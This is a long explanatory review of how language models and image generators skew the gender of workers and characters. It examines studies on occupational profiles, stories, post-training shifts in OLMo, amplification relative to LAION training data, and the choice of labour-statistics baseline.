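Suppose a program has to guess the gender of a randomly chosen worker in a job that is 60% male. If it always guesses "man", it is right 60% of the time. If it guesses at random in proportion, with "man" 60% of the time and "woman" 40%, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the time. In a job that is 90% male, the figures are 90% and 82%. Always guessing the majority is more accurate in any job with an uneven mix of men and women.

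But over 1,000 guesses, the first policy, which is more accurate, gives 1,000 men, while the second gives about 600 men and 400 women. Each of the first policy's guesses is defensible alone, and the distortion appears only in the whole set. When the character is invented, there is no right answer, so the first policy has no advantage in accuracy.

Training that rewards a model for giving the most likely answer will therefore tend to raise b, even if the model has learned the workforce shares perfectly. Lowering the temperature also raises b, because halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. A model that matched the workforce at a temperature of 1 would have b = 2 at a temperature of 0.5 and b = 5 at 0.2. Any overall shift is multiplied by the same factor.

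van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found something close to best guessing in practice. They asked four models for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, to fill a form with fields for name, age, gender and so on. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium and 1,000 from DeepSeek V3.1, and compared them with BLS figures for 2023. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender. GPT-4 did so for 99% of profiles and Gemini for 89%.

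The study also measured gender variety with Shannon entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone has the same gender. The real occupations averaged 0.66, equivalent to a split of about 83 to 17. Mistral averaged 0.15, equivalent to 98 to 2, and Gemini averaged 0.45, equivalent to about 91 to 9.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the profiles was the opposite of that in the workforce, and in 20 of those 27 the change was towards women. A program that always guessed the workforce majority would produce no such reversals. An overall shift can account for some of them. With a = 1, the best guess would be "woman" for every job that is more than 27% female. That includes chemists (36%) and doctors (46%), whom three of the four models made mostly women, but not chefs, whom all four made mostly women, or engineers, who are 15% women in the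 workforce but 78% in Gemini's profiles.

van der Linden and colleagues split their results into a shift and an exaggeration too, but with a slightly different formula. They used the workforce share itself on the right-hand side instead of its log-odds, and they measured the shift at the median occupation, which is about 36% female. GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral were 7 to 11 points above the workforce at that level, while Gemini was 8 points below. The estimate for all four together was 6 points below, which is surprising when three of the four were above.

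That negative figure depends on the regression method. It comes from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations with an unusually strong influence on the result. Under the ordinary regression in the paper's appendix, Gemini's share of women at the median occupation is about 37%, one point above the workforce, and the other three models are still about 10 points above it. The pooled estimate is therefore poor evidence that language models underrepresent women, especially as the same paper describes women as modestly overrepresented on average.

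The evidence for exaggeration is stronger, at least for three of the models. A model that copied the workforce would have a slope of roughly 4 to 5 on this study's scale. GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek have slopes of about 10 to 12 in the ordinary regression and 15 to 28 in the robust one. Gemini's slopes are 4.7 and 6.8, so it may hardly exaggerate.

### More women in a similar order

Stories show the overall shift more clearly. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025; not the OccuGender team) tested ten models from Meta, Google and OpenAI on 106 occupations. The researchers asked each model to write the opening of a story about a main character with a given job, including the character's full name. They did this 75 times per occupation, each time in a new conversation, which gave 7,950 stories per model. A program then inferred gender from the names, and it was right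 for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories the researchers labelled by hand.

All ten models produced a higher share of women than the workforce has. The average gap from BLS shares ranged from 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B to 29 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. Across the ten models, women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men were at least 80% in only five. Women were also overrepresented in jobs such as lawyer, which in reality are fairly balanced or lean slightly male.

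The shift towards women was probably not the only distortion. In the median occupation, fewer than 20% of characters were men in every model, compared with 47% in the workforce. That gap of at least 27 points is larger than the average gap for eight of the ten models. The last column of the table above shows a similar pattern, with the middle job moving by 23 points and the average by only nine. This pattern suggests that most jobs were bunched near the all-female end while a minority stayed heavily male, as one would expect if the shift was combined with exaggeration. This is an inference from summary figures, because Chen, Zhan and colleagues did not estimate the shift and the exaggeration separately.

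The ranking of occupations by gender share changed much less than the shares themselves. The models' rank correlations with the BLS shares averaged 0.56. Ignoring ties, this means a model put about 78% of occupation pairs in the same order as the BLS data.

### Stereotypes or labour statistics

Chen, Zhan and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that the models follow human stereotypes more closely than real labour data. They measure stereotypes using ratings from 2003, which Kennison and Trofe collected in *Comprehending Pronouns* to choose words for a reading experiment. People rated 405 nouns as more male or more female. The ten models' rank correlations averaged 0.65 with these ratings and 0.56 with the BLS shares.

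That corresponds to agreement on about 82% of job pairs instead of 78%. The paper reports that every correlation is significantly different from zero, but it doesn't test whether the two correlations differ from each other. The ratings have the higher correlation in all ten models, by between 0.03 (GPT-4o) and 0.12 (Gemini 1.5 Pro). But every comparison uses the same two lists, so a flaw in either list would shift all ten results in the same direction. Seven of the ten models are also from Google.

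The list of BLS shares is probably flawed, because the BLS often reports one figure for a group of jobs, while the raters and the models both responded to specific words. "Writer" and "author", for example, have separate ratings but share a single BLS category. This coarse matching adds errors to the labour data and lowers their correlation with any other measure.

Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, show how much poor matching can matter. They compared British people's estimates of the gender split in 290 roles with real figures, mostly from official statistics. The correlation was 0.85 for the 205 roles with a good match in the data. It was 0.27 for the other 85, where the official category was usually too broad or the role name fell under too many categories. The matches in the 106-occupation study may be much better than for those 85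 roles, but a modest amount of matching error would be enough to produce a lead of 0.08. Repeating the analysis with only the exact matches would be a simple check.

The age of the ratings could also skew the comparison in either direction. If beliefs have changed since 2003, the old ratings measure present stereotypes poorly, and newer ones might fit the models even better. But the models learned partly from older text, so they may reflect the labour market of earlier decades. The 2003 ratings could then fit the models better than 2023 statistics do simply because they are older. Separating the effect of belief from that of date would require comparing the models with ratings and statistics from the same year.

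The conclusion also doesn't hold for the level of the outputs. For all ten models, the average gap from the ratings was about five points larger than the average gap from the BLS shares, because the raters thought of the jobs as more male than they are. This comparison treats a rating from 1 to 7 as a percentage, which is questionable, but it still shows that "closer to stereotypes" can only refer to the order of the jobs.

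Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, used the same ratings and reached the opposite conclusion. The test gave five OpenAI models short sentences about people at work, asked for the person's gender, and recorded the probabilities of "male" and "female". All five were closer to official statistics than to the ratings. The measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance between two distributions:

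distance = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the model's probability for each gender and q is the reference share. If a model gives "male" a probability of 99% for a job whose workforce is 95% male, and raters scored the job 6 out of 7, which converts to 83%, the distance is 0.025 from the statistics and 0.14 from the ratings. The second distance is nearly six times the first, even if both lists rank the job in the same place. People tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale. In the British data, people's estimates ranged only from 15% to 84%, while the official figures ranged from 0% to 100%. Models that give near-certain answers will therefore look closer to the statistics. Bas also used different sets of jobs for the two comparisons, 404 rated entries and 316 official categories, so the two distances are not strictly comparable.

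An earlier test is also inconclusive. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models sentences with two workers and an ambiguous pronoun, and asked which worker the pronoun referred to. For "he", the models' choices had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the 2003 ratings and 0.50 with BLS data. For "she", the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. The researchers had also used the 2003 ratings to select the occupations, which probably gave those ratings an advantage.

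The ratings and the statistics overlap too much for any of these tests to separate them cleanly. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* points out that such norms record beliefs about who usually fills a role, and that these beliefs may be accurate. A model that has learned that most nurses are women will match both the ratings and the statistics. The evidence supports the claim of "more women" much better than the claim that models prefer stereotypes to facts.

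### The shift during post-training

Chen, Zhan and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the surplus of women. They point to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model that predates this kind of training and made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

The OLMo 3 study comes closer to doing so because it follows one model through its training. Gadhia and colleagues collected 9,600 stories for prompts that covered 15 occupations, with and without a university education, and left the gender unspecified. They then estimated how much each stage of post-training changed the odds of a woman compared with the base model. The last two columns below convert those odds ratios into shares.

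| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds ratio (95% interval) | If the base model gives 50% women | If it gives 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | 70% | 20% |
| After training on preferences | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | 73% | 24% |
| After training on checkable tasks | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | 76% | 26% |

An odds ratio of 3.14 is an overall shift of 1.14 on the log-odds scale, slightly more than the a = 1 of the worked example. This shift is relative to the base model, which already gave more women than the BLS reports in nearly all of the 84 occupations studied. So post-training seems to have enlarged an existing surplus of women.

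Most of the change came at the first stage, where the comparison is also weakest. A base model only continues text, so the researchers gave it the start of a first-person description to complete, but gave the later versions an instruction. The first odds ratio therefore includes any effect of the different wording. The three later versions all had the same prompts, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 between the first and last of them. The intervals in the table overlap widely, so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the increase over the base model. Both versions of the prompt also suggested filling in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", which may have drawn the models' attention to gender.

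The odds of a woman varied far more between occupations than between stages. Compared with an artist, they were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter, so the secretary's odds were more than 1,000 times the carpenter's. The model underrepresented women relative to the workforce only in the most male-dominated jobs. This again matches the last column of the first table, which combines a shift towards women with some exaggeration. But the regression assumes that each stage multiplied the odds by the same factor in every job, so it can't show whether post-training changed the exaggeration too.

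Raising the temperature lowered the odds of a woman by about as much as one would calculate for a model that leans towards women in most jobs. The odds fell by 29% for each standard deviation increase in temperature, or about 60% between the lowest setting, 0.2, and the highest, 1.0. A university education roughly doubled the odds.

The way Gadhia and colleagues chose the 15 occupations limits what can be concluded from the average gap. They started with 284 job titles from older studies, removed those that were not ordinary employment, and kept the 84 that appeared at least 500 times in the example answers used for training. They then picked the final 15 using BLS shares and a preliminary test of the base model. The selection includes male-majority jobs that the base model treated as female, others that it treated as male, and female-majority jobs that it treated as female, but no group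 of female-majority jobs that it treated as male.

Choosing jobs partly by their results can inflate the average surplus of women. The surplus appeared in nearly all 84 candidate jobs, so its direction is reliable, but its average size over the 15 selected jobs is not a good estimate for jobs in general. The odds ratios are less affected. If some jobs were selected because the base model had produced unusually many women by chance, the later versions should have produced fewer women in those jobs, but they produced more.

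### Too many women or too few

In August 2026 the University of Washington (2026) announced a finding that seems to contradict all of this. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) reported it under a headline about AI models that "practically erase" female characters from children's stories. The finding comes from *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), which studied stories about talking animals.

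The researchers gave six models a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as the river, and asked them to continue it in up to three sentences. They varied the animal, the place and the sampling temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. A program identified the pronouns referring to the animal. Only 2.2% of the stories used "she", while 40.6% used "he" and 57.2% used "it", "they" or no pronoun.

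Workforce data doesn't cover bears and rabbits, so Finkley and colleagues used as their reference a survey in which 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, had continued almost the same line.

| Author of the stories | "She" | "He" | Neutral or no pronoun | "She" as a share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 10% |
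| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% | 1% |
| *Human survey* | *13.4%* | *39.8%* | *46.7%* | *25%* |

People also used "he" more often than "she", but by a factor of about three, compared with nearly 19 for the six models together. Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write about a female animal. However, the survey used only the river setting, and the share of females in the models' river stories was 2.8%, so the factor is nearly five when only river stories are compared. Published books are also more balanced than the models' stories. Nield cites an analysis of 300 popular children's books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones.

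The paper argues that neutral language contributes to the erasure of female characters. It does in the sense that a story about "it" has no female character, and birds and cats, the animals people most often made female, were neutral in most of the models' stories. But neutrality alone does not explain the imbalance. OLMo 3 was the most neutral of the six models, and the male-female split among its gendered characters was close to the human one. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and produced the most male characters.

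Finkley and colleagues chose stories about animals partly because they suspected that developers had trained their models to avoid stereotypes about jobs such as doctor or flight attendant, but had not considered animals. If so, the male default in animal stories shows how models behave without that training. This is plausible, but the study couldn't test it. The surplus of women in OLMo 3's base model also shows that a lean towards women can exist before any post-training.

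Among studies of jobs, the choice of occupations explains part of the disagreement. A model with b above 1 will appear to underrepresent women on a list full of trades and men on a list full of caring professions. The form of the answer also matters. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) had models supply names for people in various professions, in Persian and in English, and they almost never gave engineers, plumbers or carpenters women's names. That may be close to the real share of women among plumbers and carpenters. In Gemini's profiles, however, nearly four fifths of engineers were women. The image generator Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of the 67 occupations in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026).

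Some apparent disagreements come from how evaluators count. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, which used parity as its reference, GPT-4 Turbo gave women the majority in 68% of 25 occupations and men the majority in none, even after the researchers had tried to reduce its bias. But each occupation had only 24 stories, so 13 women and 11 men were enough to count as overrepresentation, and the paper puts the overall difference between the genders at about 2%.

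OLMo 3 is the clearest case, because two of these studies tested its post-trained 7B version. In its stories about workers, women made up a larger share than they do in the labour market in all but the most male-dominated jobs. In its stories about animals, it used "he" more than three times as often as "she". Evaluators therefore can't assume that an overall shift estimated from one kind of story holds for another, even in the same model.

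## How much of a skew the training data explains

Models learn by fitting text or images that people have produced, so the simplest explanation for a gender skew is that the training data has the same skew. If women are 10% of the engineers in the data, a model that draws a woman for one engineer in ten has copied its data accurately. When a developer publishes the training data, researchers can test this explanation by comparing the share of women in the data with the share in the outputs. They call it bias amplification when the outputs are more imbalanced than the data. Always choosing the likeliest answer can cause amplification, as can sampling at a low temperature, but a poor choice of comparison can make a skew look amplified when it isn't.

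The usual formula compares two distances from an even split:

amplification = |output share − 50| − |training share − 50|

Both shares are percentages of women. A positive result means the outputs are further from parity than the training data, and a negative result means they are closer.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, applied this formula to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developers trained it on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those the model drew, so the amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50|, or 15 percentage points.

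Women were 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions stated the person's gender, but 10% in those whose captions didn't. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", don't state gender either. Compared with the training images that had similar captions, the model did not amplify the imbalance.

| Engineers used for the comparison | Women | Amplification if 10% of outputs are women |
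|---|---|---|
| Training images, caption states a gender | 40% | +30 points |
| All training images | 25% | +15 points |
| Training images, caption omits gender | 10% | 0 points |
| *US workforce* | *15%* | *+5 points* |

The last row uses the same arithmetic but compares the model's output with the workforce instead of the training data, so it measures something different. Some studies still call this amplification. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) uses the term for its finding that the share of men was about 8.5 percentage points higher in generated pictures than in global employment figures. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) uses it for a comparison with US workforce shares.

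The formula also doesn't detect reversals, such as a change from 40% women in the training images to 60% in the outputs, because it measures how far each share is from 50% but not in which direction. Seshadri and colleagues excluded jobs with such reversals from their averages.

### Why captions that omit gender show fewer women

In the LAION captions, writers stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. As a result, women make up a much larger share of the mechanics in captions that state gender than in captions that don't.

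Suppose there are 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of women and 80 of men. At those rates, the captions state the gender of about 14 of the women and 24 of the men. That leaves about six women and 56 men, so women are only about 10% of the mechanics whose captions omit gender. A model that learns the link between captions and pictures perfectly will therefore draw a woman about 10% of the time when the prompt is just "mechanic". Women would make up 20% of all the mechanics it draws only if users' prompts specified female and male mechanics as often as the captions do.

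Mechanics fit a broader pattern. Across the 62 jobs in the study, captions tended to specify a woman less often in jobs where women were more common in the pictures (correlation −0.46).

Linguists use the term "reporting bias" for the wider habit of leaving out what seems obvious and mentioning what is unusual. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) gives the example that "green banana" tends to appear more often in text than "yellow banana". It also reports that, in a 20-billion-word collection of online news, "Asian" described 0.13% of the uses of "woman", 0.05% of those of "man" and 0.02% of those of "person". The paper covers race, queerness and disability but not occupations, so it supports the general habit without showing how strong it is for jobs. The LAION captions are better evidence for that.

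Reporting bias can also distort gender splits estimated from text. Phrases such as "female mechanic" add women to the count in jobs where women are rare, while most male mechanics are simply called mechanics and so aren't counted as men.

### From 12.57 points to 4.35

Seshadri and colleagues tested how much of the apparent amplification came from such mismatches. For each job, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts and sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned the job. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, to label the apparent gender in both sets of images, and discarded any image where its confidence was below 90%.

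They then kept the generated images fixed and changed only the training images they compared them with.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that omit gender | 8.66 points |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions that also omit gender | 4.35 points |

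The similarity filter deals with differences between captions and prompts other than stated gender. A caption that mentions a "president" may refer to the head of a company, a charity or a basketball team, but the model usually drew something like a national leader. Captions may also hint at gender by describing clothing, a workplace or an activity. The researchers used a language model to turn every caption and prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then chose the captions whose numbers were closest to the prompt's. For "president", this brought up official portraits of American presidents.

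The two filters together removed about 65% of the original amplification. The pattern was almost the same in a slightly later version of Stable Diffusion, where amplification fell from 12.07 points to 3.59.

In a further test, the researchers instead changed the prompts to the model's own training captions, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure overstates the improvement, because almost 60% of the captions stated a gender and the model followed them 98.4% of the time. With only the captions that omitted gender, amplification was 2.05 points. This is a fairer test of what the model does when the prompt doesn't specify a gender, although a word such as "bearded" can still imply one.

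The averages combine prompts with very different results. For "A photo of the face of", the two filters reduced amplification from 10.24 points to 1.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For "A portrait photo of", amplification fell only by about half, from 17.57 to 8.72. The averages before and after filtering may also cover different jobs, because they leave out jobs that changed sides, and each filter changes the share of women in the training images.

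Still, the main conclusion seems sound. The researchers found by several methods that most of the gap came from comparing short prompts with captions unlike them. They tested only one family of image generators, so amplification reported for other models might not shrink by two thirds.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of people in nearly 200 million detected regions of LAION pictures. They found that a straight-line fit on how often each gender appeared with particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion trained on that collection. This does not rule out amplification, because a straight line would predict the outputs perfectly even if every output were twice as far from parity as the data.

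Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept the trained model fixed and changed how it generated pictures. This kind of model starts from random noise and removes it in a series of steps. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer, the share of men tended to rise with the number of steps, ranging from 94.9% (about 19 men for each woman) to 98.7% (about 76). In simpler models trained on data with a known imbalance, some settings made the outputs less imbalanced than the data and others made them more imbalanced. Generation settings can therefore change a skew even when the data and the trained model stay the same, much as temperature does in text models.

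### Sentences without gendered words

Seshadri and colleagues looked for training examples that resembled the prompts. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether any skew remains without the known gender associations. Its method, UnStereoEval, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here".

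To find words tied to a gender, they counted how often each word occurred near "he" and near "she" in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Their score for a word simplifies to

δ = log [rate of the word near "she" / rate of the word near "he"]

A positive score means a female association and a negative score a male one. A score of zero means the word is equally likely to appear near any given occurrence of either pronoun. The researchers picked 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write sentences containing them. They then discarded every sentence with a word that scored too far from zero. They also applied this filter to WinoBias and Winogender, two older sets of sentences about occupations.

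A model counts as neutral on a pair if it gives neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. If the two sentences were the only options, their probabilities could split anywhere from 62–38 to 38–62. Across the benchmarks, the 28 models were neutral on only about 9% to 41% of sentences. For the sentence about appreciating that someone is here, 22 of them gave the version with "he" a higher probability.

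Belem and colleagues show that bias does not come solely from gendered words in the sentence. They also suggest that it may not be a simple effect of the training data, but this is much less certain because the filter leaves several effects of the data in place.

The most important factor is the overall frequency of the two pronouns. Suppose a corpus contains "he" two million times and "she" one million times, and "vacation" occurs near 2,000 uses of "he" and 1,000 uses of "she". The rate is 0.1% for both pronouns, so the word scores zero and passes the filter, even though it occurs twice as often with "he". A model that learned this corpus perfectly would prefer "he" by two to one and would fail the neutrality test on sentences designed to contain no bias. The neutrality score here does not remove a general preference for one pronoun, unlike Kurita and colleagues' correction for BERT.

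The filter checks only the most strongly gendered word in each sentence, so it can also miss the combined effect of several weaker ones. If five words each raise the odds of "he" by 15%, and their effects multiply, together they double the odds, although each word is well within the limit.

The direction of the results shows that a surplus of "he" in the data can't be the whole explanation. On the strictly filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences, the larger models all favoured "he", with at least 42 percentage points more sentences leaning male than female. On the shortest new sentences, however, they split:

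| Model | Sentences leaning female minus those leaning male |
|---|---|
| MPT 30B | +58 points |
| OLMo 7B | +48 points |
| Pythia 12B | +21 points |
| Llama 2 70B | −27 points |
| OPT 6.7B | −51 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 points |

This looks more like a default pronoun that varies by model and sentence type than a shared social stereotype. Such defaults may be partly accidental. Retraining the Pythia models on the Pile without duplicate documents lowered the share of neutral sentences by 17 percentage points for one model and raised it by almost seven for another.

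The Pile was also only a proxy for the training data of many of the models. Pythia and GPT-J were trained on it, but Llama 2, MPT, OLMo and Mistral were trained on other collections, where the same words could have different associations. This mismatch probably isn't the main reason for the low scores, because Pythia and GPT-J also scored low. On the shortest sentences, they were neutral 12% to 40% of the time, compared with 9% to 37% for the other models.

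A stricter filter moved scores on the new sentences by only 1.3 points at most. This is unsurprising, because ChatGPT had written them around neutral words and the filter removed only 16% of them. On Winogender, the stricter filter raised the neutral share for 19 of the 21 models in the paper's main table, typically by about six points. Only 107 Winogender sentences remained, so each estimate is rough, but the consistency across models suggests that gendered words contributed to the skew in sentences about jobs.

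### Tracing a skew from corpus to language model

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model OLMo 7B with its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers retrieved up to 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words were in the majority for only 28 occupations.

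The researchers then collected more than three million outputs from the base model and two post-trained versions, and kept those that used words for only one gender. They measured the change as the share of women in the outputs minus their share in Dolma. The sign of this difference shows whether the outputs shifted towards women or men, but not whether they moved away from parity. The paper also gives each source's average distance from an even split, so readers can estimate what the amplification formula would show.

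| Source | Change in women's share from Dolma | Average distance from parity | Approximate amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 25 points | – |
| OLMo 7B, base model | −8.5 points | 35 points | +10 points |
| After training on example answers | +10.5 points | 21 points | −4 points |
| After further training on preferences | +27.1 points | 25 points | 0 points |

The base model's output was even more male than its mostly male training corpus. In the final version, the share of women was on average 27 points higher than in the corpus, but the formula shows no amplification because a surplus of women had replaced a surplus of men of about the same size. Reporting only the formula's result would therefore leave out the largest change in the table.

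Reporting bias may account for part of the base model's ten points. Thaler and colleagues counted all sentences in which a job and a gendered word occurred together, so a phrase such as "woman plumber" would add to the female count. Their prompts contained no such phrases. The result is therefore more comparable to Seshadri and colleagues' first figure, 12.57 points, than to their last, and similar filters would probably reduce it. The result depends little on the prompt or sampling method. Thaler and colleagues used 23 prompts and four sampling methods, and these choices together explained less than 3% of the variation in the outputs.

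The rise after post-training is harder to explain. The base model completed fragments such as "The plumber works", while the later versions answered requests to describe a person, so some of the increase may come from the wording. The example answers used for training were more balanced than Dolma but still contained 61% male associations. In the preference data, the answers the model was trained to favour were less male-skewed than those it was trained to avoid, with average imbalances of 12.8% and 20.4%. Training on that contrast could push a model towards women even when both sets of answers lean male. This is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the model with the contrast removed.

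Tests of OLMo 3 are the closest thing to a replication on a newer model, and their results do not fit the same explanation. The base version of OLMo 3 already generated a higher share of women than the workforce has in nearly all the jobs tested, whereas the base version of OLMo 7B generated a lower share in most. Gadhia and colleagues found that a 7.7% surplus of female words in the fine-tuning data was too small to account for the later shift. Their analysis did not cover the much larger pretraining corpus, so it cannot show where the base model's surplus of women came from.

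Amplification can also exist inside a model without appearing in the text it generates. Bommasani and Liang compared GPT-2's training data with its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for words in context, and with 250,000 texts it generated without a prompt. To measure associations in the representations, they trained a simple classifier to predict from them which gender a passage linked with a job. The representations were more gender-biased than the training data, but the generated texts were marginally less biased than the training data. Their scores for generated and training text differed by at most 0.12 across the words tested, with the generated text scoring higher on some words and lower on others.

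They call the hidden part "dormant" and warn that it could affect a model's behaviour after further training, though the experiment did not demonstrate this. Some of the extra bias in the representations may also come from the change of method, since they were measured with a classifier and the text with word counts. Comparing the two sets of text is more reliable because both were measured with word counts. Unprompted text should resemble the training mix more than answers to a short question about a nurse do. This may be why GPT-2 stayed so close to its data, as Stable Diffusion did when prompted with captions from its training data.

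### What "unexplained" means

The unexplained skew is what remains after a researcher accounts for a stated list of factors. In the Stable Diffusion study, it fell from 12.57 points before any filtering to 8.66 after removing captions that stated a gender, and to 4.35 after applying a second filter as well, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three cases.

The amount of amplification credited to a single factor depends on the order of the analysis. Removing captions that stated a gender reduced amplification by 3.91 points when done first, but by only 2.41 points when done after the similarity filter. The two filters overlap because captions that resemble a plain prompt are less likely to mention gender. A claim that stated gender "explains 31%" of the amplification is therefore true for only one order of steps.

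The remainder can be too large if the researchers missed another source of skew. Stable Diffusion reads its prompts through CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not published, so Seshadri and colleagues could not separate CLIP's associations from the image generator's. They may also have missed the effect of the number of generation steps, or hints about gender that the caption filter did not catch. The remainder can be too small if the language model used to pick similar captions has gender associations of its own. For example, if it treats captions of male presidents as the best match for "president", the filter will select training images that look more like the skewed outputs, and the training data will seem to explain more of the skew than it does.

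An unexplained skew does not show that the model has a separate bias of its own, because any of these causes could leave the same 4.35 points. To establish one of them, a researcher has to change it while holding the rest constant, as Roos and colleagues did with the number of steps. Similarly, at least 59% of the sentences in UnStereoEval were not neutral, which shows that removing strongly gendered words was not enough to make the models neutral, but not that the bias came from outside the training data.

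Explaining a skew does not justify it. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer will get a woman about one time in ten, whether the cause is the captions, the generator or both. But the explanation can help identify where to intervene. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. If captions stated the gender of male and female engineers equally often, women would be about 25% of the engineers both in captions that state gender and in those that don't. A model that matched its training data would then draw women about 25% of the time when the prompt didn't mention gender. That would remove the effect of the captions, but not the imbalance in the training pictures.

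The part of a skew that the training data doesn't explain isn't necessarily unfair. Suppose a change in the generation settings raised the share of women among the engineers in Stable Diffusion's images from 10% to 15%. Captions that omit gender could not explain this increase, but it would make the images match the US engineering workforce.

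## Which workforce supplies the base rate

In BLS data for 2023, women were 16% of engineers in the United States. They make up 20.4% of the country's engineering graduates, 26.1% of France's and 14.0% of Japan's, according to UNESCO figures published by the news site FinChannel. If an image generator draws one engineer in five as a woman, it shows too many women, about the right number or too few, depending on which of these groups the evaluator compares it with. An evaluator who uses labour statistics instead of parity still has to judge which statistic to use.

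Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century John Venn asked how likely it was that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. The death rates of Englishmen aged fifty give one answer and those of people with consumption (tuberculosis) give another. Smith belongs to both groups, and to many others. In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency, unless they have too little content to guide anyone's beliefs. His response is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, Smith has one probability of survival given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional probability of survival.

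"The share of women among scientists" is incomplete until the evaluator specifies the place, the time and who counts as a scientist. For real people, a traditional rule is to use the narrowest group with good statistics. A consumptive Englishman of about fifty, for example, would be compared with others of that description. The rule gives little help with an invented person. A prompt for "a scientist" doesn't specify whether the person is a physicist or a psychologist, or works in Brazil or the Netherlands, so several base rates fit it equally well.

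### Country and year

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* compares one set of images with both US and global labour data, which shows how much the choice of country can matter. The study used 75 prompts, 25 each for stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs and jobs with no strong stereotype. The generators refused ten requests, which left 965 images. An AI judge classified each image by whether it showed a man, and its classifications matched a human rater's on 135 of 140 images.

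| Type of job | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce | Gap | Men in the global workforce | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | +11.9 points | 84.5% | +8.5 points |
| No strong stereotype | 68.3% | 49.8% | +18.5 points | 52.8% | +15.6 points |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | +5.5 points | 19.7% | +2.8 points |

Switching from US to global data shrinks each gap by about three points but doesn't change its direction. The gap for stereotypically female jobs is too small to distinguish from zero under either baseline. The paper describes that gap as a shortage of men, but its averages show a small surplus of men. On those averages, the generators overrepresented men in all three groups, which looks more like an overall shift towards men than exaggeration alone.

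The study also scores how far each generator amplifies the workforce's imbalance, averaged over the male and female stereotypes. For 12 of the 13 generators, the score had the same sign under both baselines. The exception was Google's Imagen 4 Fast, which scored +0.6% against US data and −2.0% against global data. This reversal means very little, because the score depends on only 50 images and changing the gender in one of them would move it by about six points. The near-zero US score also averages two opposite results, an amplification of about 22% in the stereotypically male jobs and a reduction of about 21% in the stereotypically female ones.

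The labour figures are uncertain. The study's author, who works for the company behind the testing tool, collected them by asking four language models to look them up and taking the median. For a typical job, the models' answers had a standard deviation of 4.1 points for the US and 5.4 for the world, both larger than the three-point difference between the two baselines. Some of these errors should cancel out across 25 jobs, but an error that all four models shared would not.

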